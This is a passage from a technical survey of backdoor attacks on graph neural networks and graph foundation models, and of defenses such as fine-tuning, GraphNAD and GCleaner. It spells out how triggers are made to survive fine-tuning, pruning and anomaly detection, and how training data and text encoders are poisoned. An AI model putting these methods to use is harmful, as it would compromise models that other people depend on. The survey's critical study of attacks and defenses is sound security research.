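Ji and colleagues did find that a more complex classifier can weaken the attack. They altered pretrained networks so that systems using them would misclassify particular images or recordings chosen by the attacker. In a skin-cancer system, the attack's success rate fell from 98% with a simple classifier to 80% with one that included a convolutional layer. They doubt this is a practical defense, because users who rely on pretrained models often have too little data to train a complex classifier. The true relation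 between embeddings and labels may also be simple, in which case a complex classifier would learn roughly the same boundary as a simple one.

### Deeper networks

A less capable GNN might lack the capacity to learn a backdoor. Xi and colleagues tested this by pretraining GCNs with one, two and three layers on Toxicant and transferring them to AIDS. GTA's attack success rate rose with depth, from 95.4% to 98.0% and 99.1%, and clean accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.9% and 95.2%. Xi and colleagues suggest that a more complex network can memorize triggered graphs without affecting its other predictions.

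The increase in ASR is only about 11 of 300 triggered graphs, and adding depth does more than increase complexity, since it also lets the trigger reach more of the molecule. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem in a face-verification network by varying the number of filters rather than the depth. Using all the filters instead of half raised attack success by 28% and accuracy by 13.3%. Both experiments suggest that a user who shrinks the model to weaken a backdoor would also lose accuracy.

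### Why clean training may leave the backdoor alone

Under full tuning the GNN's parameters change too, so the embeddings the attacker arranged can drift apart. Let $g_{\text{clean}}$ be the gradient of the user's loss, $g_{\text{bd}}$ the gradient of the backdoor's loss $\ell_{\text{bd}}$, and $\eta$ the size of a training step. After one small step on clean data,

$$\ell_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; \ell_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{clean}} \cdot g_{\text{bd}}$$

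Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses point in similar directions. *BadGCL* relies on this case and proves, under its assumptions, that both losses fall together when the attacker has aligned the gradients. Clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged if the gradients are at right angles, and weakens it only if they conflict.

The right-angle case is plausible for an ordinary backdoor. Suppose one neuron responds to the trigger and outputs zero for every clean graph. The neuron's outgoing weights then have no effect on the clean loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero for those weights and does not change them. Real neurons are rarely this specialized, so fine-tuning can still have some effect on the backdoor.

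The location of the change also matters. In Ji and colleagues' speech-recognition test, fine-tuning easily removed changes near the network's output layer, while changes in a middle layer lasted better. Partial tuning does not change the pretrained network, and the attack succeeded every time under it, compared with 96% of the time under full tuning.

### How much plain fine-tuning removes

In *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning as a remedy. They planted GTA backdoors in three types of GNN that classified PROTEINS graphs, including GAT, a graph attention network, and GIN, which sums the vectors of each node's neighbors. They then fine-tuned the models on different amounts of clean data. Before fine-tuning, the ASR averaged 93.9%.

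| Clean data | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.4% | 86.0% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 35.8% |
| 15% | 72.1% | 58.4% | 27.3% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 38.9% | 22.9% |

According to the abstract, 20% clean data is needed to bring the ASR below 25%, but in the table only GIN's ASR falls below 25%. Part of GIN's early drop in ASR may be due to damage to the model. With 5% clean data, its accuracy was 59.7%, about what a model would score by always choosing the larger class.

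These results come from a different setting than the seemingly conflicting results of Xi and colleagues, whose backdoor survived tuning on 40% of the downstream data. Xi and colleagues' attacker arranges embeddings for a classifier that the user will train from scratch, while Zhang, Sun and colleagues' attacker supplies a complete model, which the defender fine-tunes for the same task. The datasets, trigger sizes and attack code also differ, so neither result can be used to predict the other.

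Work on larger pretrained models also finds that fine-tuning weakens many backdoors. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025), which presents an attack on models that users adapt by tuning a prompt, treats further prompt tuning on a few clean examples as a defense because real task features are expected to overwrite malicious ones. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* reports that older attacks succeeded less often after fine-tuning, while its own attack, which anchors the backdoor to stable parameters, kept a high ASR.

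### Fine-tuning with a teacher

Zhang, Sun and colleagues' own method, GraphNAD, starts by fine-tuning a copy of the suspicious model on clean data. This copy becomes a teacher for the original model, the student. At each layer, the defender computes how strongly the network responds to every node $v$:

$$A_v = \frac{\deg(v)}{\max_u \deg(u)} \sum_i |F_i(v)|^p$$

Here $F_i(v)$ is the $i$th number in the node's vector at that layer, and $p$ is 2 by default. A node with the vector (1, 2) and half the maximum number of neighbors gets 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 2.5, while one with the vector (3, 0) and the maximum number gets 9. Clean graphs barely activate the backdoor, so squaring is used to enlarge differences that would otherwise be small. The student then trains to match the teacher's pattern of responses and how the teacher's vectors change between layers, and to classify the clean graphs correctly.

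The main test used GIN models, four datasets and three attacks: GTA, Zhang and colleagues' random fixed subgraph, and Motif-Backdoor, which chooses its trigger from small patterns that recur in the data. With a stated 3% of clean data, GraphNAD reduced the ASR below 5% in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack. For GTA on PROTEINS, the ASR fell from 95.5% to 1.5%, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.6%.

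An ablation gives a more direct comparison with plain fine-tuning. Its accuracies fit only the AIDS dataset.

| Training on clean data | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 38.7% | 91.2% |
| Plus changes between layers | 10.3% | 90.0% |
| Plus response patterns | 3.6% | 89.7% |
| Plus both | 0.6% | 97.5% |

Matching the response patterns accounts for most of the backdoor removal. The jump in accuracy in the last row is harder to interpret because the printed percentages imply test sets of different sizes. The first three accuracies fit a test set of 340 graphs, the number left from the original 400 after the defender takes 3% of the dataset. The last fits 280 graphs, the number left if the defender takes 6%. GraphNAD's accuracies in the main test also fit 6%, so the full method may have had twice as much clean data as stated.

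Zhang, Sun and colleagues also trained a version of GTA against GraphNAD's response-pattern loss. GraphNAD still reduced this version's ASR to between 0% and 7.9%, but accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations. On AIDS, using clean molecules from another dataset for the defense cut GTA's ASR to 0.5% or less but lowered accuracy from 99% to 91% or 82%, depending on the substitute dataset.

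### Removing a trigger the defender has to guess

A defender can also try to reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it. Adaptive triggers have no single pattern to find, but one reconstructed trigger might stand in for many because these triggers can make different graphs' embeddings more alike. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.47 without triggers, 0.79 with GTA's triggers and 0.87 with the fixed subgraph.

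The GCleaner defense trains its own trigger generator. The generator replaces the least important nodes of clean graphs and searches for triggers that make the graphs' embeddings similar, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The defender then trains the model to give each graph the same output with and without the reconstructed trigger, using a fine-tuned copy of the model to help preserve its predictions on clean graphs.

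With 3% clean data, GCleaner reduced GTA's ASR from 83–100% to 2–7% on four datasets. On AIDS, triggers reconstructed at random positions also fooled the model every time, but training against them left GTA's ASR at 17.5%, compared with 2.0% when the defender replaced the least important nodes. The random search may have found an ordinary weakness of the model instead of the backdoor. GraphNAD and GCleaner were tested on graph classification, and their designers leave node classification to future work.

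## Can the attacker choose the label without knowing the downstream task?

GTA's attacker needs labeled graphs from the user's task, but someone who tampers with a general-purpose model may have none. A graph foundation model is a GNN that developers pretrain on graphs from several fields, usually without labels, so that other people can adapt it to their own tasks. An attacker might plant a backdoor in a model trained on shopping data and never learn that a library uses it to sort papers by subject, and the target class may not exist at the time of the attack.

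The attacker can still control which embedding triggered inputs get. Suppose a trigger gives every triggered node the embedding (4, 0). One user's classifier might label that point "databases" and another's "robotics". Each classifier gives triggered nodes the same label every time, but the attacker chose neither label. Some papers count this as success, so a high attack success rate (ASR) can mean either that triggered inputs all get the same label or that they get the label the attacker wanted.

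### GCBA: no labels in training, but a known class

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks*, attacked encoders trained with contrastive learning, which uses no labels. Their attack, GCBA, still assumes the attacker knows the target class and can find a few of its members. In a citation network, for example, the attacker could collect some security papers by hand.

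GCBA uses an optimized fixed trigger, one extra node with the same features for every victim. In many citation datasets each feature is either 0 or 1, so the attacker can't adjust it by small amounts. Instead, the attacker learns a flip probability for each feature and flips the features with the highest probabilities, up to a set budget. With starting features (1, 0, 0), flip probabilities (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) and a budget of one flip, the trigger becomes (1, 1, 0).

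An attacker who can modify the encoder minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bkd}} = -\mathbb{E}\ \text{sim}\big(f'(v \oplus \delta),\ f'(\tilde v)\big)$$

Here $v \oplus \delta$ is an ordinary node with the trigger attached, $\tilde v$ is a known member of the target class, $f'$ is the altered encoder, and sim is a measure such as cosine similarity. The loss pulls triggered nodes toward the target class, much as GTA's attack loss does. Another term keeps clean embeddings close to the original encoder's. In a version called the natural backdoor, the attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and optimizes only the trigger's features.

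A third version poisons the training data. The attacker attaches the trigger node to 10% of the nodes in the target class, and the victim trains the model. Contrastive training deletes random edges from each of the two copies it compares, so the trigger's edge sometimes survives in only one. When that happens, training pulls the triggered node's embedding toward that of a clean node in the target class.

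Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling which edges survived. The ASR was 81.2% when the trigger was always in exactly one copy, 100% when it was always in both, and 7.4% when it was in neither. The pull between copies can therefore create the backdoor, but having the trigger appear alongside target-class nodes worked better.

On Cora, with the contrastive method GRACE, the attack success rate (ASR) was 96.2% for data poisoning, 96.3% for the altered encoder and 98.5% for the natural backdoor. Altering the encoder lowered clean accuracy by 8.8 points. The natural backdoor was less reliable in other settings, with an ASR of 64.5% on the BlogCatalog social network under another training method. Its triggers also transferred less well between encoders, probably because the attacker fits each trigger to one encoder.

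### CrossBA: the same class every time

*Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) presents CrossBA, an attack that removes the need for examples of the target class. The attacker controls pretraining but knows nothing about the user's data, classes or prompt method. CrossBA uses one trigger of three connected nodes for every input. Because the attacker doesn't know the classes, the attack targets the embedding of the trigger itself.

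Let $E$ be the encoder, $\Delta$ the trigger and $D$ the pretraining graphs. The backdoor loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bdk}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D}\Big[-\text{sim}\big(E(G \oplus \Delta),\, E(\Delta)\big) + \lambda\, \text{sim}\big(E(G \oplus \Delta),\, E(G)\big)\Big]$$

The first term pulls the embedding of every triggered graph toward the trigger's own embedding. The second pushes it away from the embedding of the graph's clean version. If a triggered graph has similarity 0.9 to the trigger and 0.3 to its clean version, and $\lambda$ is 1, the loss for that graph is −0.6.

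The attacker alternates between adjusting the trigger's features and adjusting the encoder. Other loss terms preserve the encoder's normal embeddings and make the trigger's features resemble those of the node it attaches to. The target embedding changes with the trigger, but it always belongs to an actual graph. A freely optimized embedding could be far from anything the encoder normally produces, so an anomaly detector might flag it.

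After this training, triggered graphs gather around one point, and a user's classifier will probably give them all the same label. Lyu and colleagues define the target class as whichever class contains that point, so their ASR measures how consistently triggered graphs get the same label. The ASR was above 85% in every test, across three prompt methods and five kinds of mismatch between pretraining and use. In one test, they pretrained encoders on a network of photography products sold by Amazon and applied them to citation networks. The ASR was 99% or 100% in all 24 combinations of task, prompt method and encoder. Clean accuracy was at most six points below that of a model without the backdoor.

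GCBA cannot run in this setting as designed, because it needs members of the target class. Lyu and colleagues made two variants that instead target the center of a cluster of pretraining embeddings. One picks the cluster at random, and the other picks it for its distance from the other clusters. In the Amazon test, the variants' ASR ranged from 0% to 100%, and they often ruined clean accuracy. CrossBA also withstood edge pruning better in that test, with an ASR above 90%, compared with below 50% for the variants.

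The paper argues that prompts help the backdoor spread because they make the user's graphs look more like the pretraining graphs to the encoder, and the attacker trained the trigger on the pretraining graphs. The supporting theorem gives an upper bound on the backdoor loss in the user's task, which falls as triggered graphs with the prompt become more similar to triggered pretraining graphs. However, users train the prompt on clean graphs, so nothing ensures that it has this effect on triggered ones. Lowering an upper bound also need not lower the loss itself. In the experiments, changing the number of prompt tokens made little difference to the attack success rate.

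### GFM-BA: choosing the label after deployment

CrossBA gives the attacker one target embedding, and the user's classifier determines its label. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* describes GFM-BA, which prepares 500 target embeddings and lets the attacker choose among them once the user's system is running.

These destinations, called prototypes, are embeddings of real nodes from the pretraining graphs. The attacker wants them spread out so that at least one is likely to fall in any class a user might define. Farthest-point sampling does this by starting with one embedding and repeatedly adding the one farthest from all those already chosen. If the embeddings lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 10 and the attacker starts at 0, the method adds 10, then 5, then 1.

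The paper argues that this method covers more classes when the classes are farther apart. Its proof uses the largest class radius, $\rho$, and the smallest distance between class centers, $\Delta$. Every point in a covered class is at most $2\rho$ from a chosen point, and every point in an uncovered class is at least $\Delta - 2\rho$ away. The method is therefore certain to pick an uncovered class next only if $\Delta$ exceeds $4\rho$. Classes of radius 1 would need centers more than 4 apart, and real classes often overlap. The argument also concerns classes in the sampled data, but the attacker needs to cover the classes of an unknown task.

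The attacker then trains a generator that takes both the features $x_i$ of the attacked node and a prototype $e_j$:

$$x_{ij}^{\text{tri}} = \text{MLP}\big([x_i \,\|\, e_j]\big)$$

The double bar joins the two vectors end to end. The output is the feature vector that the three trigger nodes share. One network can therefore make triggers for any node and any of the 500 destinations. EUMC's tests did not include a target-aware generator of this kind.

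The generator's loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{eff}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ste}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{per}}$$

The effectiveness loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{eff}}$ rewards high cosine similarity between the triggered node's embedding and the prototype. The stealth loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ste}}$ rewards similarity between the trigger's features and those of the attacked node. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{per}}$, prepares the triggers for fine-tuning. In the experiments, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. The encoder stays frozen throughout, as in GCBA's natural backdoor, so GFM-BA may not be a backdoor in the strict sense.

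Once a user has built a classifier, the attacker attaches triggers for different prototypes and observes which label each one produces. In a system that ranks papers, for example, the attacker could publish dummy papers that cite the target paper and watch a public leaderboard. When a prototype produces the desired label, the attacker uses it for other nodes too.

The paper says this takes a few trials but doesn't give a number. If each prototype were equally likely to fall in any of seven classes, the attacker would need seven trials on average. A class with only 1% of the prototypes would take about 100. Each trial also changes the real graph, so a long search might attract attention.

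### Triggers that tolerate fine-tuning

The persistence loss addresses the risk that fine-tuning moves the embeddings. In the paper's preliminary experiment, fine-tuning changed most of an encoder's parameters only slightly and a few of them a lot. The attacker therefore looks for triggers that do not depend on those few parameters.

The attacker does not have the user's data, so they imitate unfamiliar graphs by blending pairs of pretraining graphs. They then estimate the sensitivity of each parameter $\theta_k$ on the blends:

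$$\mathcal{I}(\theta_k) = \Big(g_k\theta_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_k \mathbf{H}_k \Theta\Big)^2$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the pretraining loss with respect to $\theta_k$, $\mathbf{H}_k$ is that parameter's row of the Hessian, and $\Theta$ contains all the parameters. The formula comes from model pruning, where engineers use it to find parameters they can delete with little effect on the loss. This importance is only a proxy for what the attacker needs to know, since a very important parameter can still change little during fine-tuning.

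The attacker makes five copies of the encoder, adds random noise to the most sensitive 20% of the parameters in each, and computes the effectiveness loss on every copy. The persistence loss is the mean of these five values plus their variance. For example, with two copies and losses of −0.9 and −0.5, the mean is −0.7 and the variance is 0.04, for a total of −0.66. A trigger that scored −0.7 on both copies would have a slightly lower, and therefore better, total of −0.7. Training therefore pushes the generator toward triggers that work about equally well on all the copies.

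### How well the choice works

The experiments used three foundation models and five datasets. For each dataset, the team pretrained the models on the other four and gave the user five labeled examples per class. The table shows the ASR on GCOPE, a model that links graphs from different fields through artificial nodes. "Any class" counts an attack as successful when triggered nodes consistently get the same label, and "chosen class" also requires that label to be the one the attacker wants.

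| Dataset (classes) | CrossBA, any class | CrossBA, chosen class | GFM-BA, any class | GFM-BA, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (7) | 100% | 14.29% | 100% | 90.40% |
| CiteSeer (6) | 100% | 16.67% | 100% | 89.06% |
| PubMed (3) | 100% | 33.33% | 100% | 100% |
| Photo (8) | 74.00% | 9.25% | 93.20% | 84.53% |
| Computers (10) | 79.80% | 7.98% | 94.40% | 78.54% |

For CrossBA and the two GCBA variants, every chosen-class figure is the figure in the other column divided by the dataset's number of classes, so the two columns contain the same information. On Cora, CrossBA sends every triggered node to one class, which is the desired class in one case out of seven, so its chosen-class figure is 100% divided by seven, or 14.29%. On Photo, it is 74.00% divided by eight, or 9.25%.

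GFM-BA's scores are evidence that an attacker can choose the label without knowing the task in advance. The scores were even higher on the other two foundation models, SAMGPT and MDGPT, at 93% to 100%. GFM-BA's lead over CrossBA is weaker evidence for its design, because GFM-BA has 500 destinations and feedback from the user's system, while CrossBA has one destination. An attacker could train several CrossBA triggers with different destinations and try each one. The paper doesn't test this, so it is unclear how much the generator contributes to the choice of label.

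GFM-BA has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy because it does not change the encoder. On MDGPT, models attacked with CrossBA were 11 to 23 points less accurate than models attacked with GFM-BA, which is more than the six points that Lyu and colleagues found on other models.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and a static trigger

After edge pruning with a similarity threshold of 0.1, GFM-BA's ASR ranged from 81% to 100% across all models and datasets, compared with 35% to 91% for CrossBA. On GCOPE, GFM-BA's ASR rose after pruning, from 93.2% to 100% on Photo and from 94.4% to 100% on Computers. Pruning may have removed some of the attacked nodes' real neighbors, giving the trigger more influence.

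The fine-tuning test covered SAMGPT and MDGPT on three datasets.

| Model | Dataset | CrossBA after fine-tuning | Drop | GFM-BA after fine-tuning | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMGPT | Cora | 90.5% | 4.7 | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| | Photo | 87.4% | 9.4 | 96.0% | 4.0 |
| | Computers | 91.4% | 0.6 | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| MDGPT | Cora | 93.8% | 1.4 | 99.3% | 0.7 |
| | Photo | 78.0% | 4.6 | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| | Computers | 79.6% | 2.4 | 98.4% | 0.8 |

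After fine-tuning, GFM-BA still had a higher ASR than CrossBA in every row. But CrossBA has no protection against fine-tuning and lost less than five points in five of the six rows, so the fine-tuning seems to have been mild. The Photo and Computers test sets also have only 100 nodes each, and the smallest differences amount to less than one node per run.

Both tests counted an attack as a success if it consistently produced the same class, whichever class that was, so fine-tuning could move a prototype into a different class without lowering the score. This would not affect an attacker who runs the trials after fine-tuning, but a later update could force them to search again.

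In an ablation on SAMGPT with Photo and Computers, replacing the generator with one static trigger lowered the ASR under pruning. This supports the paper's argument that adaptive features help a trigger blend in with its neighbors. It doesn't show that they help the attacker choose the class, because this test also accepted any consistent class. Another variant aimed at a single random embedding and did worse at reaching a chosen class. That variant removes all 500 prototypes, so the comparison can't show whether farthest-point sampling beats picking 500 nodes at random.

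### STAG: when the classes have names

Some foundation models classify nodes using text descriptions of the classes. They work on text-attributed graphs, in which each node has a text, such as a paper's abstract. During training, a graph encoder learns to give each node an embedding close to that of its text. The model can then classify a node by comparing its embedding with those of the class descriptions.

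Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) attack this link between graph and text with STAG, presented in *Trojaning the Alignment*. Their attacker knows the target class and has texts from it, so STAG does not solve the problem of an unknown task. The attack is still difficult because the victim trains the graph encoder privately, and each poisoned node's own text pulls its embedding back toward the correct class.

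In STAG, the attacker therefore poisons a public graph without changing any labels and also supplies the victim's text encoder. The attacker keeps the encoder's original weights frozen but adds a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors that the encoder processes before every text.

On the graph side, a generator takes the embedding of a node's text and outputs the trigger's edges and features. It trains against a surrogate graph encoder to bring triggered nodes close to $c_t$, the average embedding of the target class's texts. The similarity measure is

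$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \cos(a, b) - \|a - b\|_2$$

The second term also penalizes differences in length, which the cosine ignores. For the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0), the measure gives 1 − 2 = −1. The attacker does not know how the victim's model processes embeddings after the graph encoder, and two vectors that differ only in length might receive different labels.

The attacker inserts a fixed phrase into the poisoned nodes' texts, then trains the soft prompt so that a text with the phrase matches the triggered graph, while ordinary texts still match their clean graphs. When the victim trains on the poisoned data, the text and graph in each poisoned example both indicate the target class.

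The trigger's nodes need texts, which people can read. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 writes five candidate texts for each trigger in the style of the target class, and the attacker picks the one whose embedding is closest to the generated features. Since the match is never exact, the attacker trains the generator on slightly shifted features so that the attack tolerates the difference. The attacker also trains it to preserve the average and spread of the number of neighbors per node.

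The table compares STAG with an adapted CrossBA on three text-aligned models. Each cell gives the ASR followed by clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | CrossBA | STAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GraphCLIP | 67.3% | 32.2% / 13.8% | 93.2% / 68.3% |
| | GraphGPT | 92.5% | 35.6% / 73.2% | 97.7% / 94.6% |
| | G2P2 | 62.5% | 33.2% / 16.9% | 100% / 59.6% |
| OGB-arxiv | GraphCLIP | 31.2% | 37.3% / 18.5% | 98.6% / 28.9% |
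| | GraphGPT | 42.8% | 25.8% / 11.3% | 93.6% / 43.3% |
| | G2P2 | 22.3% | 42.7% / 8.7% | 100% / 18.9% |

CrossBA's ASR was only 25.8% to 42.7% on these two datasets, and it often ruined clean accuracy. It did better on the other two. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, it reached 76.6% against GraphCLIP without any loss of accuracy. In the original CrossBA, the attacker also trains the graph encoder. Here the victim trains it, so the adapted version may be much weaker than the original. STAG's ASR was at least 92.4% on all four datasets, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 points.

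Lin, Gao and colleagues also measured whether poisoned nodes ended up closer to the target class's text than to their own class's text. On Cora with GraphCLIP, 97% did under STAG, compared with 6% with only the graph trigger, the same as in clean training, and 5% with only the text trigger. This is good evidence that each trigger fails alone because the other half of the training pair stays clean.

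STAG's triggers were also hard to filter out. The ASR averaged at least 95.2% on Cora and OGB-arxiv under pruning and two kinds of anomaly detection. On a measure of how predictable text is to the language model GPT-2, where lower means more natural, the trigger texts scored 58.4 and clean texts scored 53.4. Without the loss that keeps trigger features close to the target class's texts, the trigger texts scored 20,712.7.

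The amount of poisoning would be much easier to notice. By default, the attacker poisons 40% of the available nodes and attaches eight new nodes to each. If the 40% refers to Cora's training nodes, the attacker would poison about 650 nodes and add about 5,200 to a graph that originally had 2,708. The paper reports that the ASR was also high with 10% poisoned, which would still add about 1,300 nodes.

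### Attacking the prompt

An attacker can avoid the problem of unknown classes by waiting until someone adapts the model to a particular task. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked graph prompts in *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?*, and *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* extends this approach to models that combine graphs and text. In the latter paper, the attacker publishes a malicious prompt for a trustworthy pretrained model. The attacker controls the prompt tuning and has the task's labeled data, so they can pick a class.

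The attack, DTGBA, uses a language model to reword the attacked node's text slightly and connects the node to a small trigger subgraph. A trained generator selects existing nodes from the graph for this subgraph and decides which of them to connect, so the attacker doesn't need to write texts for them and their texts are natural. Of the two triggers, the subgraph accounts for most of the attack's success. In a test of four rewording instructions on Cora, adding the reworded text changed the ASR by only about 2% in either direction.

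With three trigger nodes and five labeled examples per class, DTGBA had an ASR of 94.4% against GraphCLIP on Cora. Clean accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 70.7% for a clean prompt. With a single trigger node, the ASR was still 84.4%. The attacker can also tune the prompt on one dataset and use it on another with the same classes. A prompt tuned on Cora had an ASR of 89.0% on CiteSeer.

Further prompt tuning by the user weakens this backdoor. Tuning on ten clean examples per class cut DTGBA's ASR on Cora from 92.9% to 55.7%. Three older attacks adapted to the same setting, including GTA and UGBA, fell to about 16%, close to chance for seven classes. A variant that adds random noise to the prompt during the attacker's training kept an ASR of up to 72.8%.

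## How much must the attacker know?

Attackers often give up one kind of access but keep another. CrossBA's attacker knows nothing about the user's task but trains the encoder, while STAG's supplies the text encoder and never touches the graph encoder. Five kinds of access matter: the model's parameters, its architecture, the training data and labels, the task the model will serve, and, at the time the attacker makes the trigger, the input under attack. An attacker may be able to see some of these without being able to change them. The table shows what each attack needs.

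| Attack | Model parameters | Architecture | Training data and labels | Downstream task | Target input at attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, graph classification | Changes the GNN's; does not know the classifier's | GNN only | Small labeled sample from the user's task | Knows the task and target class | The graph around the trigger's location |
| GTA, node classification | Changes the GNN's; also has the classifier | GNN and classifier | The whole graph | Knows the task and target class | The subgraph to replace and its surroundings |
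| TRAP | None | Unknown | Training graphs and labels; changes some of both | Knows the task and target class | The whole graph |
| UGBA | None | Unknown | Training graph and labels; adds nodes and labels | Knows the task and target class | The node's features |
| CrossBA | Changes the encoder's | Encoder only | Pretraining graphs | Unknown | Nothing, since the trigger is fixed |
| GFM-BA | Reads the encoder's | Encoder only | Pretraining graphs | Unknown at first; needs trial queries later | The node's features |
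| STAG | Adds a soft prompt to the text encoder; does not know the graph encoder's | Text encoder only | Public graph; adds nodes and text but cannot change labels | Knows the task and target class | The node's text |

### What "black-box" leaves out

Xi and colleagues call GTA "downstream-model-agnostic" because the attacker does not know the user's classifier or fine-tuning method. The attacker still has full control of the GNN that feeds the classifier, which is why Yang, De Vel and colleagues describe the same attack as white-box. In the node-classification version, the attacker also has the classifier, so "downstream-model-agnostic" no longer applies. That version needs fewer labels because its losses compare predictions with the target class or the original model's predictions, not with nodes' true labels.

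Yang, De Vel and colleagues call TRAP black-box because the attacker sees neither the victim's parameters nor its architecture. However, the attacker trains the surrogate on the same dataset the victim will use, and UGBA assumes the same kind of access. On a social network, the attacker would need a copy of the user graph, every user's features, and the labels the platform trains on. An outsider might find these harder to get than the victim's architecture.

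Lin, Gao and colleagues call STAG's setting gray-box. They argue that the attacker cannot change labels because the victim assigns them privately and the public graph does not contain them. But STAG's attacker averages the texts of nodes labeled with the target class and picks the nodes to poison from the labeled training nodes. Both steps use the labels they say are private. An attacker could probably collect enough target-class texts by hand, but one who doesn't know which nodes the victim will train on might waste some of the poisoning.

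*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* assumes that the attacker fully controls pretraining, but its attack, GFM-BA, may need less access. GFM-BA leaves the encoder unchanged, so anyone who downloaded a public encoder and its pretraining graphs could train the same trigger generator.

### Guessing the architecture

An attacker who poisons data has to hope that triggers built on a surrogate also work on the victim's model. Yang, De Vel and colleagues give two reasons why they might: inputs that fool one neural network often fool others, and most GNNs combine information from neighbors in broadly similar ways. Data poisoning also helps because the victim's model trains on the triggers, so they can work even if they don't fool it at first, as long as it can learn to recognize them.

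*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* tested UGBA and GTA with a two-layer GCN as the surrogate. The victim models were another GCN, a graph attention network (GAT) and GraphSAGE, which handles a node's own vector separately from its neighbors'. The table shows the ASR without a defense and its standard deviation over five runs.

| Dataset | Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
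| Cora | GTA | 98.9 ± 0.8% | 99.5 ± 0.4% | 72.3 ± 27.7% |
| | UGBA | 98.8 ± 0.1% | 92.7 ± 2.1% | 99.3 ± 0.7% |
| Pubmed | GTA | 92.8 ± 2.9% | 92.7 ± 3.5% | 91.2 ± 1.5% |
| | UGBA | 96.3 ± 1.2% | 96.0 ± 0.9% | 100 ± 0.0% |
| Flickr | GTA | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 66.2 ± 34.9% |
| | UGBA | 96.9 ± 2.3% | 98.9 ± 0.3% | 96.5 ± 4.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | GTA | 75.2 ± 1.4% | 55.5 ± 2.3% | 94.3 ± 2.5% |
| | UGBA | 98.8 ± 0.1% | 91.0 ± 0.8% | 100 ± 0.0% |

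UGBA transferred well, with an ASR of at least 91% in every case. GTA was much less reliable against GAT on Cora and Flickr. Its average on Flickr was 66.2%, with a spread that could come from, for example, three runs at roughly 95% and two at roughly 23%. The spread matters as much as the average to an attacker who can poison the data only once.

GTA's instability may have causes other than a mismatch between surrogate and victim. On OGB-arxiv, GTA did better against GAT than against a GCN, the surrogate's own architecture. SBA-Gen uses random triggers and needs no surrogate, yet its results also varied most against GAT, with standard deviations of 18 points on Cora and 20 on OGB-arxiv, compared with at most 7 for the other two architectures. Both attacks poisoned randomly chosen nodes in this test, and random selection also made UGBA's results more variable. The instability may therefore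 come from GAT and the choice of nodes as much as from GTA's generator.

UGBA had a similar problem when the victim used edge pruning. On Flickr, its ASR was 99.9% against a GCN and 98.9% against GraphSAGE, but 72.2% against GAT, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points.

To evade pruning, UGBA's generator keeps the similarity of trigger edges above a threshold $T$. Dai and colleagues found that $T$ had to be above about 0.2 on Pubmed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, roughly the values below which their defender deleted edges. An attacker with the training graph can estimate this cutoff without seeing the defense. For instance, if the defender removes the least similar 10% of edges, the attacker can compute every edge's similarity and find the value below which the lowest 10% fall. This estimate does not help against a defense that measures something else.

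### Wider layers and different architectures

Yang, De Vel and colleagues tested TRAP on the same three architectures and on GIN. The surrogate was a GCN with layers of 16 and 8 units. The victims' layers were first the same size, then twice as wide. Each cell shows the ASR at the same width, then at double width. FRANKENSTEIN is a dataset of molecules, labeled by whether they cause mutations.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE |
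|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN | 96% → 88% | 82% → 88% | 98% → 98% | 100% → 98% |
| Fingerprint | 72% → 64% | 86% → 84% | 76% → 60% | 59% → 55% |
| PROTEINS | 78% → 80% | 56% → 62% | 69% → 53% | 56% → 44% |
| WinMal | 76% → 78% | 72% → 89% | 61% → 54% | 61% → 70% |

TRAP's triggers transferred, but less reliably than UGBA's did in node classification. The high scores on FRANKENSTEIN are also less impressive than they look, because the clean models had learned little, which makes their predictions easier for a trigger to change. GraphSAGE's clean accuracy was 59%, while always choosing the larger class would give 55%.

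Doubling the width lowered TRAP's average only from 75% to 73%, while GTA's fell from 57% to 45%. Yang, De Vel and colleagues conclude that GTA is sensitive to the victim's structure. But the fixed subgraph's average fell almost as much, from 50% to 40%, even though it uses no surrogate. The same researchers suggest that universal triggers work less well on more complex models. This effect could also explain much of GTA's drop, so the test is weak evidence that GTA depends on a matching surrogate. The test was also mild, because the victims had the same number of layers as the surrogate and trained on the same data.

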